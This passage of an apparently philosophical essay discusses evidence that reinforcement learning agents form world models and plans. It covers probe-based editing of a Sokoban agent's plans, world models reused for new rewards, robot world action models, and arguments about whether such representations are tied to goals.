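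Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things from the activations for each square: whether the agent would later step onto that square and from which direction, and whether it would later push a box off the square and in which direction. The probes did far better than probes given only the board, so they were not simply computing the answers themselves.

Together, the readings usually traced connected paths from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it sometimes abandoned a path that was blocked. When the experimenters made it stand still for the first five steps, the readings predicted its later actions more accurately.

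The experimenters then built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The experimenters added the probes' direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate movement to the activations at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random directions.

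| Layer edited | Agent walks the long path: probe directions | Random directions | Box takes the long route: probe directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| **2** | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| **3** | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely between sets, but the difference is large in the third layer for both kinds of level. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the rest of the plan changed to fit the edit. This is good evidence that the agent has an inner plan and acts on it. "Model-free" therefore describes how designers built the agent, and such an agent may still learn to do something like the search Butlin has in mind.

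Bush and colleagues' editing experiment is weaker evidence of a belief-like state. The edited states represent what the agent will do and how that will affect the boxes. A state that represents a box as about to go left also helps make the agent push it left, so it resembles Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. The agent must also register facts, such as where the walls are. The researchers give examples of it planning in unfamiliar levels where walls appear or disappear, but they didn't edit its representation of a wall to see whether its plans changed accordingly.

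The agent also always had the same goal of getting the boxes onto the targets. One could train a goal-conditioned version that sometimes had to keep a certain box off every target. If making this agent represent a wall that isn't there changed its routes appropriately under both goals, that would be much better evidence of a decoupled representation.

### One world model, new rewards

The most direct way to keep facts separate from goals is to train a world model before giving the agent a goal. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) reports experiments in which agents first explored without a task, driven by rewards such as one for curiosity. The experimenters then tested whether the world model could serve several reward functions for Walker, a simulated walking body, without further practice. When the agent received information about its body's position and movement, it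 did as well or nearly as well as an agent trained on the task. Craftax, a game in which high rewards require more complex planning and memory, was harder.

Designers can also build this separation into an agent. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) argue that neural world models generally learn representations tied to the training task. In their model, the part that predicts reward can therefore use only a few structured, symbolic components of the model's inner state. The model can then adapt to a new reward function without further experience if the function uses the same symbols. For example, if a robot had symbols only for food and water, its designers could reverse the values of those two, but they couldn't make it seek salt because it would have no symbol for salt.

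*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) describes a related method that represents the current situation and the goal in the same structured form and estimates reward from their similarity. On 2,454 action sequences from five domains, its estimates were 60% and 8% closer to the true rewards than those of two other methods, on a standard measure of distance. Planning with these estimates raised success rates by 21.64% on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and by 12.40% on ScienceWorld, compared with agents that reacted without planning.

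Robots provide a harder test. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a system that predicts both a robot's actions and video of what will happen. On ten tasks absent from its pretraining, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it got 39.5% of the way to completion on average. Its highest score was 85.7%, for taking a hat off a mannequin. Pretrained systems of another kind, which turn images and instructions into movements, averaged 16.3%, even though their training might have included some of the tasks.

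Those other systems often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was, apparently because grasping had dominated their training. In that respect they behaved like detection systems, since seeing an object triggered the same response regardless of the goal. DreamZero did better, but it still left most of the work undone, with an average of 39.5%. The two kinds of system also differ in more than whether they predict the future.

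*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) examines why a world model may fail when the goal changes. In one training task, Push-T, experts push a block into position. When they are far from the block, they nearly always move towards it. In a new task, Avoid-T, the agent has to steer clear of the block, which requires familiar positions and movements in unfamiliar combinations. A world model trained on images from Push-T performed poorly on Avoid-T.

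Suppose experts far from the block move towards it 98% of the time. A world model that ignores the chosen action and always predicts movement towards the block will be right in 98% of such cases in training, but wrong whenever the agent turns away. Its predictions reflect what someone pursuing one particular goal tends to do rather than how actions change the world.

To look for this mistake, Nam and colleagues kept the situation fixed, replaced the action with alternatives and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. It changed less in situations where the experts' goal had left them little choice of action. They acknowledge that low sensitivity doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, but it fits the explanation.

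They tested five world models that learned from images and three simpler ones that received the true positions of everything relevant to the task. Some of the new tasks only required the agent to move through free space. Others required precise contact with an object, such as pulling out a peg after training only on inserting one. With the true positions supplied, planning in free space was at least as good as on the original tasks. Planning got worse on the contact tasks, and prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

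The models that learned from images generally lost more. In a simple two-room task, they predicted movements along the new routes better than before but planned worse, so less accurate prediction didn't cause their failure there. Nam and colleagues suggest that how a model represents positions can distort differences that matter for planning.

The free-space results are encouraging because the models that received true positions reused what they had learned for a new goal. The contact results indicate that what a separate world model learns can still depend on the goals behind its training data. Data from exploration without a task should help, since an agent that wanders will sometimes move away from the block. But few robots can safely try every movement in every situation.

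### Are these representations still tied to action?

Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* that representations in reinforcement learning are directed at goals from the start. They are responding to radical enactivists, philosophers who claim that someone can chase and grasp a swirling leaf without representing it. They reply that reinforcement learning does involve representations, but that these serve to represent the expected outcomes of actions rather than to describe the world. The success of these representations depends on how much reward they bring, not on whether they are true.

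They discuss two kinds of representation: the estimated value of a situation, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, and a forward model, which predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. They hold that even a forward model represents the simplified environment specified in the algorithm, not real hands and leaves. A robot picking up a real leaf does need its simplified environment to correspond well enough to the leaf's position, size and distance. But some of the feedback from the real world may only cause adjustments, without representing anything.

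Their argument is convincing about values. A thirsty robot and a hungry one can assign different values to the same room without either being mistaken, because the values depend on each robot's goal. The argument is less convincing about forward models. "If I go left, I will reach food" is about an action, but its function isn't to produce that action. A robot avoiding food could use it as a reason to go right, so this information can be decoupled in Sterelny's sense.

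Reward does matter more than truth for an agent whose rewards never change. Suppose the robot at the junction wrongly represents the water on the right as juice worth 0.5. As long as both are worth 0.5, the mistake does no harm. If juice becomes worthless and water doesn't, the robot will avoid a path it should take. The more often an agent's goals change, the more of its errors will eventually reduce its reward, so an agent with varied goals benefits more from representing the world accurately. Richens and colleagues prove a similar result, that the longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate the recovered model is guaranteed to be.

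Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) question this separation in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, proposing that the factual and evaluative sides of an agent's world model emerge together from its goal. Someone who wants to cross a busy road has to register the pedestrian signal, while someone who wants a taxi has to register which cars are free. In another of their examples, a person walking to a park can treat all routes as equivalent. If she also wants coffee on the way, that goal requires her to distinguish routes that pass her favourite café from those that don't.

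Goals clearly affect what an agent attends to and which details it can ignore. But to divide the routes correctly, the walker must already have information about where the café is, and she had it before she wanted coffee. The framework allows for such information, because Amir and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, and they don't address how it acquires one. Her goal may determine how she groups the routes, but she uses the same facts about the streets whether or not she wants coffee.
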